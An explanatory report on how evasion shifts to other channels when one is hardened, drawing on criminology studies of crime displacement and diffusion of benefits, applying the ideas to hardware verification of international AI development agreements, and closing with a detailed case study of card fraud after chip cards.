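# Displacement of evasion to unmonitored channels after detection is hardened

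## What displacement of evasion is, and the question it raises for AI

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would ban or limit the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these proposals rely on monitoring hardware, because developers build such systems on large clusters of specialised chips that inspectors could in principle find and watch. If this monitoring worked well, would the forbidden work stop, or would it move to older chips, smaller sites or countries that nobody was monitoring?

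Displacement of evasion is a shift of evasion to another channel, place, time or method because someone has hardened the first channel. A channel is one way of carrying out a forbidden activity. For card fraudsters, using counterfeit cards in shops is one channel and using stolen card numbers online is another. Hardening a channel means raising the chance of detecting or blocking evasion through it. Criminologists have studied the same problem, which they call displacement, in burglary, robbery and fraud since the 1970s.

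*Displacement* (1994), Hesseling's review of 55 studies, uses a definition from the criminologist Thomas Gabor. Displacement is a change in an offender's behaviour, still by illegitimate means, that is meant to get round a preventive measure or some other unfavourable condition. So the same offender must keep offending, and must have changed behaviour because of the measure or condition.

### The types of displacement

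Thomas Reppetto listed five types of displacement in a 1976 article, "Crime Prevention and the Displacement Phenomenon". Offenders can change the place, time, target, method or offence. Later criminologists have mostly kept his list.

- Place: after cameras went up in four London Underground stations, some thefts and robberies shifted to the 15 stations in the same sector that had none, and above all to the seven closest. Hesseling takes this case from a 1980 evaluation.
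- Time: a five-week campaign in Plymouth urged drivers to lock their cars, and some car crime moved to the early hours of the morning.
- Target: Britain made steering column locks compulsory on new cars at the start of the 1970s. In 1969 new cars had made up 20.9 percent of thefts, and by 1973 their share was down to 5.1 percent, but thieves turned to older cars and the overall theft rate stayed roughly constant, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types*, part of an American manual for police analysts.
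- Method: when British post offices put up barriers to stop robbers coming over the counter, some robbers tried sledge-hammers.
- Offence: police patrols in busy places might lead pickpockets to take up shoplifting instead. This example, a hypothetical one, comes from EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a short paper by the European Crime Prevention Network.

Several of these changes can happen together. Hesseling imagines a burglar who moves to a new neighbourhood, uses new tactics and works at a different hour. Some changes also force others, since a new target is often in a different place.

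Some lists add a sixth type, the replacement of one offender by another. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives the example of the port of Rotterdam, where employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port tightened its security. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* treats replacement separately, because displacement refers to what offenders do so that they themselves can continue. This stricter usage is better for working out why people switch. A treaty designer still has to count replacements, because the forbidden work continues no matter who does it.

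### Three things that resemble displacement

An evader who stays in the hardened channel and learns to beat the new defence is adapting. Bicycle thieves did this when they found that a ballpoint pen would defeat a widely used lock and went on stealing bicycles secured with it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Expect offenders to react* uses "adaptation" more broadly, for the slow process in which offenders as a whole, including newcomers, discover new weaknesses after a measure has been in place for some time. The narrower sense is more useful here because a defender needs a better version of the same measure to counter adaptation, but has to watch something else as well to counter displacement.

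The border between the two depends on how the channel is defined. The police manual classes the post-office robbers' use of sledge-hammers as displacement of method. But the robbers were attacking the same counters and still had to get past the same barriers, so they could equally be said to have tried to adapt and mostly failed. Hesseling reports that robberies at 1,300 London post offices fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985, while failed attempts rose. A workable test is that an evader has stayed in the channel if the new method still has to get past the hardened defence.

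It is harder to rule out growth that has other causes. Researchers who see crime rise near a protected area tend to assume that the protection pushed it there, but Hesseling warns that the number of offenders, the supply of opportunities or the general crime trend may have changed at the same time. In St. Louis, home burglaries rose for a while in the areas around a new programme of foot patrols. The evaluator, writing in 1977, suspected that the rise had more to do with changes such as new houses and shopping centres than with criminals the patrols had driven out.

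Better recording can make crime appear to shift when offenders have not changed their behaviour. Gabor's *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* limits the term "displacement" to genuine changes in offenders' behaviour and excludes adjustments made inside the criminal justice system. New names on a list of suspects after a crackdown may likewise belong to new offenders or to old ones the police have only just discovered, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Watch for other offenders moving in* points out.

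Crime records can also understate displacement. Thwarted burglars might turn variously to robbery, cheque fraud or drug dealing, and the criminologist Ken Pease observed that even total displacement of this kind would be lost in the ordinary variation of crime rates. EUCPN adds that the displaced crime may fall outside the district or remit of the police force that caused the move. Displacement therefore tends to shift crime to where records are poorest, so a lack of evidence for it is less reassuring than it looks.

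### Diffusion of benefits and net effect

Hardening one channel sometimes reduces evasion in unhardened channels. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), called this diffusion of benefits and collected cases that earlier researchers had treated as oddities, under labels such as "halo effect" and "free bonus". In one case, the operator of a fleet of 80 double-deck buses in the north of England put working cameras on two buses and dummies on three more, and vandalism and graffiti dropped sharply across the fleet. The operator had also taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the police had used the film to catch some young vandals. Children knew that some buses had cameras but not which ones.

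Clarke and Weisburd explain such cases by two processes. In deterrence, offenders overestimate the risk of being caught because they cannot tell how far the new measure reaches. After a university library installed an electronic security system for books, thefts of audiovisual cassettes, which the system could not detect, fell as steeply as thefts of books. In discouragement, the risk may not change, but the reward no longer seems worth the effort. On one British housing estate, burglars had been breaking in for the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, and the risk of burglary fell across the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter to empty.

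Both processes depend on what offenders believe, and offenders can correct mistaken beliefs. Clarke and Weisburd grant that the schoolchildren might eventually have worked out how few buses had cameras. A government trying to evade detection, with time, money and its own sources of information, should be harder to bluff than a schoolchild, so the diffusion recorded in studies of petty crime is a doubtful guide to how it would behave.

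Weighing displacement against these gains requires the net effect, which is the fall in evasion in the hardened channel minus any rise that the hardening caused elsewhere. When benefits diffuse, evasion also falls elsewhere, so the net effect is larger than the fall in the hardened channel alone.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Consider geographical and temporal displacement* gives an example of how easily an evaluator can misjudge displacement. Three similar areas each have 100 crimes. The police act in one of them, and crime there falls to 75, while it rises to 110 in the area next door and stays at 100 in a distant area. An evaluator who uses the neighbouring area as the control will conclude that the police prevented 35 crimes, counting the fall of 25 plus a rise of 10 that they assume would otherwise have happened. But crime stayed flat in the distant area, where the police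 had no influence, so the 10 extra crimes next door were probably displaced, and the net effect is 25 minus 10, or 15 crimes prevented.

Diffusion reverses the error. If crime next door had fallen to 90, the true net effect would have been 35, but an evaluator using the neighbouring area for comparison would have reported 15. Something like this seems to have happened on the London Underground. Hesseling's source found that crime moved to stations without cameras, but Clarke and Weisburd cite an evaluation, published a year earlier, in which theft and robbery also fell at nearby stations. Its researchers attributed this to coincidence.

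CREST found some sign of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that examined it, and the next section discusses how often it occurs. Even a reliable count would not show how severe the new offences are. Criminologists call displacement benign when the new offence does less harm than the old one, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when it does more.

### Training, compute and thresholds

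AI models of the kind these agreements address are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, or more. Training sets those numbers. A computer uses the model to predict each next word in a piece of example text, measures how far the prediction was from the real word, and changes every number slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition on big tables of numbers. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are built to do thousands of these operations at once, which makes them far faster at this work than ordinary processors. They also have very fast memory to keep them supplied with data.

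Compute is the computing power that developers use to build or run AI systems. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reaches roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the numerical precision common in training. A single H100 would need 10^10 seconds, or a little over 300 years, to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. Ten thousand H100s would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. In practice they would take rather longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Each chip does only a share of the work, and the chips must keep combining their results, so developers prefer to put them in one building with very fast connections.

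Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, counting a chip with a tenth of an H100's speed as a tenth of one. The measure ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may not be equally good for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates about 10,000 H100-equivalents with a facility drawing 10 megawatts, as much power as several thousand homes use.

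A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, or the size of cluster, above which a rule applies. Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and note that the drafters of an agreement can express it in FLOP (total compute) or FLOP/s (speed). The choice matters for displacement because a limit on speed would miss a smaller cluster that ran for much longer, whereas a limit on total FLOP applies however slowly the training run proceeds.

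Compute verification means the checks by which parties to an agreement confirm how AI chips are held and used. In the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), these checks are meant to ensure that chips are not doing prohibited work, such as large-scale training. Displacement depends on the checks' coverage, the share of usable channels they monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten, who want every combination of chips above the threshold monitored, restrict their analysis to AI accelerators. They set aside consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors and leave open whether anyone could use those to break an agreement. The appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the difficulty of defining an AI chip among the problems in deciding what to monitor.

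The distinctions from criminology apply to AI with little change. A developer who trains a forbidden model on a declared and monitored cluster, and lies about the job, is adapting inside the channel. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as escape from the control regime, a separate problem from finding hidden chips. A developer who moves the same job to an undeclared site has displaced it. Small clusters may also become more useful regardless of any treaty, because the compute needed for a dangerous capability may fall over time. Inspectors who start looking for small sites will also find some that were there all along.

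The analogy with crime is weaker when judging net effect. A police force that prevents most burglaries has succeeded even if some burglars move elsewhere, but an agreement against catastrophic AI risks might fail because of a single covert project. The number of projects that move to unmonitored channels therefore matters less than how far the best-equipped of them could still get, and how much time and money it would need to move.

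This report begins with three cases from other fields: card fraud after banks introduced chip cards, spam after email filters improved, and doping after laboratories gained new tests. In each case, defenders hardened one channel while evaders could still use others. The records are uneven, but they give some evidence about both the hardened channel and those left open.

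## When evaders switch channels and when they stop

An evader whose channel has become riskier can carry on, move to another channel or give up. The usual way to predict the choice comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in the benefits and costs they face. The theory does not require them to know the true risks or to calculate quickly.

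### The choice between channels

Becker writes p for the chance of conviction, f for the punishment in money terms and Y for the income from the offence. U stands for utility, the satisfaction that a sum of money gives the offender. A would-be offender can then expect

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

because a convicted offender in this model keeps Y but pays f. If every extra unit of money gives the same satisfaction, the expression reduces to Y − p × f. Y is itself the value of the evasion minus what it costs to carry out, so every channel has a net value:

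net value = value gained − cost − (chance of detection × penalty)

This version assumes that every detected evader incurs the penalty. The evader compares the channels with one another and with stopping, which has a net value of zero.

Suppose there are two channels, each with a penalty of 200. Channel A is worth 100, costs 10 and has a detection chance of 0.1. Channel B is worth 60, costs 20 and has a detection chance of 0.05.

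| Situation | Net value of A | Net value of B | What the evader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 100 − 10 − 20 = 70 | 60 − 20 − 10 = 30 | Uses A |
| A's detection chance rises to 0.6 | 100 − 10 − 120 = −30 | 30 | Moves to B |
| B's cost then rises from 20 to 55 | −30 | 60 − 55 − 10 = −5 | Stops |

Hardening channel A leaves the number of evasions unchanged but reduces the value the evader obtains from 100 to 60. A defender who only counted offences would miss this reduction, and would report complete success if they counted offences in channel A alone or complete failure if they counted them in every channel.

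The evader switches from A to B once A's detection chance passes 0.3, the point at which A's net value has dropped to 30, the same as B's. Without B, the evader would stay in A until it became unprofitable at a detection chance of 0.45. Money spent on raising A's detection chance beyond 0.3 therefore has no further effect on this evader and would be better spent on B. The defender could make B unprofitable by raising its cost to the evader by more than 30, or by raising its detection chance from 0.05 to above 0.2.

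Raising the penalty from 200 to more than 800 would also make B unprofitable. A penalty for the offence, whatever the method, applies to every channel, including ones the defender has not thought of. But its deterrent effect is proportional to the chance of detection, so a larger penalty makes no difference in a channel where that chance is zero.

An evader who knew about both channels and preferred A while B was available must be worse off after moving to B. An evader who did not know about B might start looking for alternatives because of the hardening, and might find one better than A. Even when the evader is worse off, society may not gain, since displacement can be malign.

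Evaders act on the detection chance they believe a channel has. Suppose that after A is hardened, the evader wrongly thinks that B's detection chance has risen to 0.3. B then appears to net minus 20, so the evader stops, even though B's actual detection chance has not changed. Clarke and Weisburd described this kind of deterrence.

An evader's response also depends on its attitude to risk. Becker shows that an offender who likes risk responds more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and that the reverse holds for one who dislikes risk. He cites studies of seven serious crimes, based on data from American states, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Either those offenders liked risk or the simple model does not fully describe them. A cautious government might instead give up a channel because of a small chance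 of a very heavy penalty.

### What makes one channel a substitute for another

Becker notes briefly that the risks and punishments for competing offences affect how often a person commits any given one, but he does not say which offences compete. Cornish and Clarke (1987) address that question in *Understanding Crime Displacement*. They argue that offenders are more likely to switch between offences with similar "choice-structuring properties", the features that make an offence attractive or unattractive to a particular person, such as the size of the payoff, the risk, and the skills and equipment required. A burglar who meets a strong lock already has the skills and tools to try the house next door, but may not know how to forge a cheque.

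In the model, these skills are part of the cost of entering B, which varies among evaders. In an example with 100 evaders who all use A, their costs of entering B are spread evenly from 0 to 100. B is worth 60 to each of them and carries an expected penalty of 10, so it is profitable only for those who can enter it for less than 50. When A becomes unprofitable, half move to B and half stop. Displacement is only partial even though all 100 are equally motivated.

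Bennett and Wright (1984) asked burglars what they did when something prevented a burglary, and 43 percent said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. After a police crackdown in a London park, street prostitutes told Roger Matthews (1990) that they had stopped because the obvious alternative area was too far away to be worth the trip.

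Some costs of switching arise only once. Suppose that B, which nets 30 each time, also requires 150 at the outset for equipment and training. An evader who expects to use B four times will stop, and one who expects to use it fifty times will pay. Professionals can spread such costs over many offences, so the same hardening that makes an occasional offender give up may only briefly reduce a professional's income.

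Some earlier theorists held that the amount of crime depends on how many people are disposed to it, so blocking one opportunity just sends them to the next. The criminologist Nick Tilley responded by asking whether crime would rise if everyone removed their locks, alarms and guards. Almost anyone would say yes, so adding such measures must prevent some crime. This is a good argument against total displacement in general, but we can infer little from it about a single new measure. Locking one door in a street of open ones may prevent nothing, even though locking every door would prevent a great deal.

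### How evaluators measure displacement

Bowers and Johnson (2003) devised the weighted displacement quotient to measure how far residential burglary moves when a scheme protects one area. It needs three areas, each with a count of crimes before and after the measure. H is the hardened area, N is its neighbour and C is a control area that the measure could not have affected. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the quotient is

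(N₁/C₁ − N₀/C₀) ÷ (H₁/C₁ − H₀/C₀)

The top line measures how crime in the neighbouring area changed compared with the control, and the bottom line does the same for the hardened area. Dividing by the control count removes any trend that affected all three places.

Suppose crime falls from 100 to 60 in the hardened area, rises from 100 to 110 in the neighbouring area and stays at 100 in the control area. The numerator is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10 and the denominator is 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40, so the quotient is −0.25. A quarter of the crime prevented in the hardened area moved next door, leaving a net reduction of 30 crimes.

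Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, explains how to interpret the quotient. A value above zero indicates diffusion of benefits, and a value above 1 means the neighbouring area improved more than the hardened area did. Between 0 and −1, displacement cancelled only part of the gain. Below −1, it outweighed the gain. These readings apply only if the hardening worked. If crime in the hardened area rose relative to the control, the denominator changes sign, and an improvement in the neighbouring area would look like displacement.

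Police in Lancashire, in the north of England, ran a programme in a deprived neighbourhood of mostly rented homes, with better lighting and fencing, youth work and stricter enforcement. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* gives the weighted displacement quotient as 0.411, but the counts printed beside it give 0.26. That still indicates diffusion of the benefit to the surrounding area, but considerably less of it. The page correctly estimates that the programme prevented about 131 crimes in total. About 104 of those were in the neighbourhood and 27 in the surrounding area, and dividing 27 by 104 also gives 0.26.

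The Lancashire diffusion might also be luck. If crimes occur independently of one another, the difference between two counts of this size typically varies by about 18 by chance, and the surrounding area recorded a fall of only 21. The quotient doesn't account for this random variation. It also becomes erratic when a measure has little effect. If crimes in the hardened area fall from 100 to 98 while those in its neighbour rise from 100 to 104, the quotient is −2, which suggests severe displacement based on a handful of crimes.

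Cahill calls the results descriptive for this reason, and she applied the quotient to several areas and periods to check whether they held. She studied the rebuilding of public housing in two American cities and drew two rings around each site, one extending to 1,000 feet and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. The results consistently indicated diffusion in Washington but were mixed in Milwaukee, where some indicated displacement.

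The quotient's more important limitation for this subject is that it counts offences, not their value. The evader in the two-channel example, who moved from A to B and lost 40 percent of the value, would therefore score −1, or total displacement.

### What the reviews found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that change the setting of a crime, such as locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved (displacement) or benefits had spread (diffusion). Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion in 27 percent, so at least 47 percent showed neither. When crime did move, the amount displaced was on average smaller than the gain from the measure.

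The percentages are shares of observations, and each evaluation supplied between five and six observations on average. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and the results should serve only as a general guide. A rise in nearby crime is consistent with displacement even if something else caused it.

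Evaluators had also looked for some types of displacement much more often than others. Most examined movement to another place, which appeared in 23 percent of the observations that concerned it. Only 14 percent of all observations concerned a switch to other targets, but displacement appeared in 33 percent of those. Only 5 percent concerned movement to another time, and displacement appeared in 36 percent of those. Offenders may change their hours and targets more readily than their neighbourhoods, or evaluators may have checked for the less-studied types only where they already suspected them. Either explanation fits the data. The overall figure of 26 percent mostly reflects movement to another place, which researchers find easiest to measure.

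Most of the evaluations that reviewers collect treat displacement as a side issue, but David Weisburd and colleagues (2006) made it the main subject of a controlled study in Jersey City, New Jersey. Police cracked down on two sites, one known for drug dealing and the other for prostitution, and left the neighbouring blocks alone. Observers recorded street activity in both the targeted and neighbouring areas, and researchers interviewed offenders. The drug dealing and prostitution did not move to the neighbouring blocks, where conditions tended to improve. Offenders explained that working elsewhere was risky because other offenders controlled those areas. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count of police records, but it comes from two sites, and both were markets, where offenders who move have to bring their customers along, unlike burglars.

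*Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 44 studies of patrols, crackdowns and similar police work in small areas, and pooled the results of the 16 with enough data in a meta-analysis. Crime fell significantly in the places where police acted. In the surrounding areas the change was too small to distinguish from chance, though it leaned towards a fall in crime rather than displacement.

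*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 43 studies of measures covering medium-sized or large areas, where displacement might be more common, or at least easier to detect, than in smaller ones. All the studies were quasi-experimental, meaning that the measures weren't randomly assigned to places. Across the 20 studies it pooled, crime fell in the areas with the measures, and there was no significant overall evidence of displacement or diffusion.

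The most recent of these reviews, by CREST, covers studies published up to March 2021. It found some displacement in 38 of 69 studies, or 55 percent, double the figure Guerette and Bowers reported in 2009. The two figures are closer than they seem, because CREST counted a study if it contained any sign of displacement, while Guerette and Bowers counted each observation separately. CREST also reports diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that measured it. That rate is high enough to make selection a concern, because researchers may be more likely to write about diffusion when they find it.

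These reviews have similar findings, but they are not independent, because several studies appear in more than one review. The safest conclusion is that when police or property owners protect one place against ordinary crime, most of that crime does not move to nearby places.

### Whether the record holds for determined evaders

The offenders in these studies were mostly burglars, thieves, vandals and street dealers, who worked close to home and often acted when an opportunity came up. A burglar who gives up for the day loses little. But a professional fraudster depends on the income, and a government that has decided to break a treaty presumably thinks the stakes are high.

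Suppose both channels are worth ten times as much, so that A is worth 1,000 and B is worth 600, while the costs, the original detection chances and the penalty of 200 stay the same. If detection brings only the penalty, this evader stays in A even after its detection chance rises to 0.6, because A still nets 870 and B nets 570. To drive this evader out of A, detection has to end the evasion as well as punish it. If it does, and a detected evader gets none of the channel's value, the hardened A nets 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 − 120 = 270. B nets 0.95 × 600 − 20 − 10 = 540, so the evader moves to B. The defender would have to raise B's detection chance above 0.72 to make this evader stop. On the same assumption, about 0.15 would be enough to stop the original evader.

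Some studies look at richer and better organised offenders. In *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008), the economist Dean Yang studied a customs reform in the Philippines that tightened enforcement against one method of avoiding import duties. Importers used that method less and turned to another, and Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance was unchanged. The shift was larger for products with high tariffs and large import volumes. He took this as a sign that switching had a fixed cost, which only the larger operators found worth paying. CREST's review includes a study in which pirates changed tactics after ships and ports improved their security.

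Another difficulty is that most researchers looked only near the protected area, counting crimes within a ring drawn around it. That makes sense for burglars, who seldom travel far and prefer streets they know, but a fraudster can attack a bank in another country without leaving home. Researchers can learn little about such long-distance displacement from a ring of 2,000 feet. Even the larger areas in Telep's review were places where a local measure might push local offenders.

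Follow-up was also often short, and switching can take time. Kate Bowers, Shane Johnson and Alex Hirschfield (2004) evaluated a scheme that put locked gates across the alleys behind houses. Burglary in the area fell substantially, but burglars who could no longer get in from the back used the front and other entry points more often, a change that did not show immediately. Comparing one year before with one year after would catch some shifts but miss slower ones, and a state might spend years preparing an alternative.

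These reasons all suggest that the reviews understate how much a determined evader would move. But even a determined evader may have no other channel to use if evasion requires a rare skill or a scarce machine. In the example, B is worth 60 because it still delivers most of what the evader wanted. If the evader needed everything that A offers, B might be worth nothing, and the evader would have to stay in A or stop. A government may also be deterred by penalties that a burglar does not face, such as sanctions or the collapse of an agreement it partly relies on.

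The rates in these reviews cannot show what one government would do. To work that out, an analyst has to estimate the value, cost and detection chance of each channel that government could use, and then determine which remain worthwhile. Researchers can observe the same choice in card fraud, where offenders work for profit and can reach their targets from anywhere, and banks record losses by channel.

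## Card fraud after chip cards

Payment cards are the usual textbook example of displacement. After banks issued cards that were hard to copy, fraudsters who had used counterfeit cards in shops turned to online purchases, where they needed only the details printed on the card. Banks and regulators have published enough figures to check how much of this account is right.

### Why fraudsters could copy the stripe but not the chip

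A terminal reads the same data from a card's magnetic stripe at every purchase, so it cannot tell the original card from a copy. Fraudsters obtained this data by skimming, which means secretly reading cards as customers used them at cash machines and payment terminals.

EMV cards, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, carry a chip that holds a secret key. For each payment, the chip uses the key to compute a new code that the bank can check and that works only once. In a 2025 briefing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Fumiko Hayashi says this makes it virtually impossible to replicate or reuse the information. The chip does not stop someone from using a stolen card, so many countries also require the cardholder to enter a personal identification number (PIN).

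The chip does not protect online payments because no terminal reads it. The shopper types in the card number, the expiry date and usually a three-digit code. These are the same for every purchase, so a thief who copies them can reuse them, as with data copied from a magnetic stripe. Fraud in online, telephone and postal orders is called card-not-present fraud.

### How the liability shift pushed shops to adopt the chip

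A chip only helps if the shop's terminal can read it. In the United States, the bank that issued the card generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, so a merchant who kept an old terminal saved money and risked little. No American law required the switch to chips, but the card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that from 1 October 2015 the loss would pass to the merchant if the card had a chip and the merchant's terminal could not read it. If both sides had adopted the chip, or neither had, the issuer would still pay.

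Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, measured merchants' incentive to buy chip terminals. In the first year, fraud on signature-based stripe payments cost merchants over $9 per $10,000 of sales, compared with about 2 cents on chip payments. The gap exists mostly because issuers cover most fraud losses on chip payments, but it was the relevant comparison for a merchant deciding whether to buy a terminal. Chip payments rose from under 5 percent of in-person spending on credit cards and ordinary debit cards in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022.

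During the transition to chip cards, some small and medium-sized merchants bought terminals but waited months for the certification they needed to use them. Visa temporarily excused merchants from the smallest counterfeit losses, and petrol stations had until October 2020 to switch. Merchants bear counterfeit losses through chargebacks, in which the issuer takes the money back from the merchant. Hayashi and colleagues found that fraud chargebacks rose at petrol stations even though the liability shift did not yet apply to them. They thought fraudsters were probably working harder to exploit the magnetic stripe while it still worked.

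### The record in Britain, France and Australia

Britain began moving to EMV in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006. France completed its EMV rollout by the end of 2006, but all French banks were issuing an earlier kind of chip card by 1994. Australia started in 2008, shifted liability in April 2013 and April 2014, and set a deadline of the end of 2016 for cash machines.

Douglas King's *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (2019) compares the three countries from 2010 to 2017. The 2017 figures in the table below are from his paper, except the Australian counterfeit figure, which is from the *Fraud Report 2022* (2022) by AusPayNet, the Australian payments industry's self-regulatory body. The later figures are from AusPayNet's *2025 Australian Payment Fraud Report* (2025) and the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the British banks' trade association.

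| Country and year | Total card fraud | Fraud per value spent (basis points) | Counterfeit | Card-not-present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2017 | £566m | 7.0 | £24m | £409m |
| Britain, 2025 | £595m | 5.7 | £4.7m | £424m |
| Australia, 2017 | A$561m | 7.5 | A$31m | A$476m |
| Australia, 2024 | A$913m | 7.9 | A$6.2m | A$816m |

Counterfeit fraud collapsed in both countries, though not immediately. UK Finance dates the continuous British decline from 2008, two years after the country had nearly completed its move to chip cards, and attributes it to both British chips and the later spread of chips abroad. Until other countries adopted chips, fraudsters could copy the stripe on a British card and use the copy there. Finextra's *Chip technology shifts Australian fraud landscape* reported that early in the Australian rollout, skimming fraud on Australian cards fell by 38 percent at home but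 by only 13 percent overseas. Australian counterfeit fraud then rose again for a time after the liability shift, because many cash machines still read stripes.

Fraud with lost or stolen cards, which the PIN was supposed to prevent, rose in Britain from £44.2 million in 2010 to £92.5 million in 2017 and £109.8 million in 2025, and is now more than twenty times the counterfeit total. Thieves watch or film people entering their PINs and then steal the cards. Some of the 2025 losses came from contactless payments, most of which need no PIN.

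French card statistics do not show counterfeit fraud separately because there is so little of it, 1 percent of fraudulent domestic payments in 2017. The overall French fraud rate rose steadily from 2010 to 2015, then fell to 5.4 basis points in 2017, the lowest of the period. The amount stolen fell by nearly 10 percent that year. King found that both the rise and the fall closely followed card-not-present fraud.

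These series begin too late to cover the years when displacement should have been strongest in Britain and France. For that period, Hayashi relies on earlier research. In a companion briefing for the Kansas City Fed, she reports that the card-not-present fraud rate rose significantly in many countries during the 2000s, immediately after they adopted chips. This is the best evidence for the textbook account, because growth in online spending alone would not raise the rate.

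### How online shopping inflates the money figures

Fraud losses equal the fraud rate multiplied by spending, so they can rise without any payment becoming riskier. Between 2011 and 2021, American online and other remote debit card spending over the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks grew from $360 billion to $1.8 trillion. At a constant fraud rate of 15 basis points, chosen for illustration, losses would have grown from $540 million to $2.7 billion.

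British card fraud losses rose 55 percent from 2010 to 2017, from £365.2 million to £566.0 million, but growth in card spending accounts for the whole increase. The fraud rate fell from 7.4 to 7.0 basis points of card spending. Dividing losses by these rates implies that spending grew 64 percent, from about £494 billion to £809 billion.

The same calculation gives a different result for Australia. Spending grew by about 39 percent between 2010 and 2017, while fraud rose from A$204 million to A$561 million and the rate almost doubled, from 3.8 to 7.5 basis points. At the 2010 rate, fraud in 2017 would have been about A$284 million, so spending growth leaves roughly half the actual total unexplained.

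Even an overall rate can mislead when shopping moves online. Suppose fraud takes 1 basis point of spending in shops and 20 online, and neither rate changes. If 10 percent of spending is online, the overall rate is 2.9 basis points, and if 30 percent is online it is 6.7. The overall rate rises because customers have moved to the riskier channel, even though fraudsters have not changed their behaviour. This probably explains some of the Australian increase, and only a separate rate for online payments can remove the effect.

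### The American exception

Hayashi calculated separate rates for American debit cards, using Federal Reserve data for every second year from 2011 to 2021. She distinguished two kinds of network. Dual-message networks (Visa, Mastercard and Discover) send one message to approve a payment and another to settle it. They share infrastructure with credit cards and have traditionally relied on signatures. Single-message networks, such as STAR and PULSE, grew out of cash-machine networks and normally ask for a PIN.

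The card-not-present fraud rate rose more slowly after October 2015 than before. If chips had driven fraudsters online, it should have risen faster. On dual-message networks, the rate rose from 14.3 to 16.9 basis points between 2013 and 2015, before the migration could have had much effect. Over the next two years the increase was under 2 basis points, and between 2017 and 2019 it was a little over 2. The slowdown was sharper on single-message networks, where the rate rose from 2.1 to 8.5 basis points before the migration and by less than 3 in the next two years, then fell.

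Fraud in shops did not fall as expected either. On dual-message networks, counterfeit fraud dropped from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back at 9.1 by 2021. Lost-or-stolen fraud almost tripled between 2015 and 2021, from 1.6 to 4.5. Overall card-present fraud on these networks rose from 10.1 basis points in 2017 to 14.9 in 2021, while on single-message networks it fell from 6.5 to 3.7. In 2021, the card-present rate was slightly above 1 basis point in France and below 1 in Australia.

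One of Hayashi's two explanations for the slow growth online is that American fraudsters had little reason to move from shops to online fraud. Chip cards still carried magnetic stripes, which a terminal could use if it could not read the chip. American credit cards and dual-message debit cards did not require a PIN, and in 2018 the networks dropped the signature requirement. Hardening had not made fraud in shops unprofitable.

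The other explanation is timing. Many countries began moving to chips in the early 2000s, when online sales may have been too small to justify spending much on protecting them. By 2015 American online sales were large, and card networks, issuers and merchants had already adopted several defences. The American card-not-present fraud rate was lower than the French or Australian one until very recently, which supports this view. Both explanations may be true, and the rates alone are not enough to separate them.

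Hayashi's data come only from issuers subject to a federal cap on debit card fees, whose cards account for more than two-thirds of ordinary debit spending. They omit credit cards and end in 2021. The reports do not show how these issuers' payments divide between shops and remote purchases, so Hayashi assumed the same division as in the whole industry. She also notes a study by the PULSE network in which the average card-not-present fraud rate rose from 26.1 basis points in 2019 to 41.6 in 2023, but that study weights every participating issuer equally, so small issuers count for more than their share of payments.

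Figures covering both credit and debit cards look much more like a textbook case of displacement. King reports Federal Reserve estimates that in-person fraud fell from 12.2 to 9.3 basis points between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud rose from 15.5 to 18.7. He cautions that one year is too short a period to judge by. Without annual rates from before 2015, it is also impossible to tell how much of the rise in remote fraud continued an earlier trend, as it did on debit cards. The American exception is therefore well supported for debit cards but unproven for credit cards.

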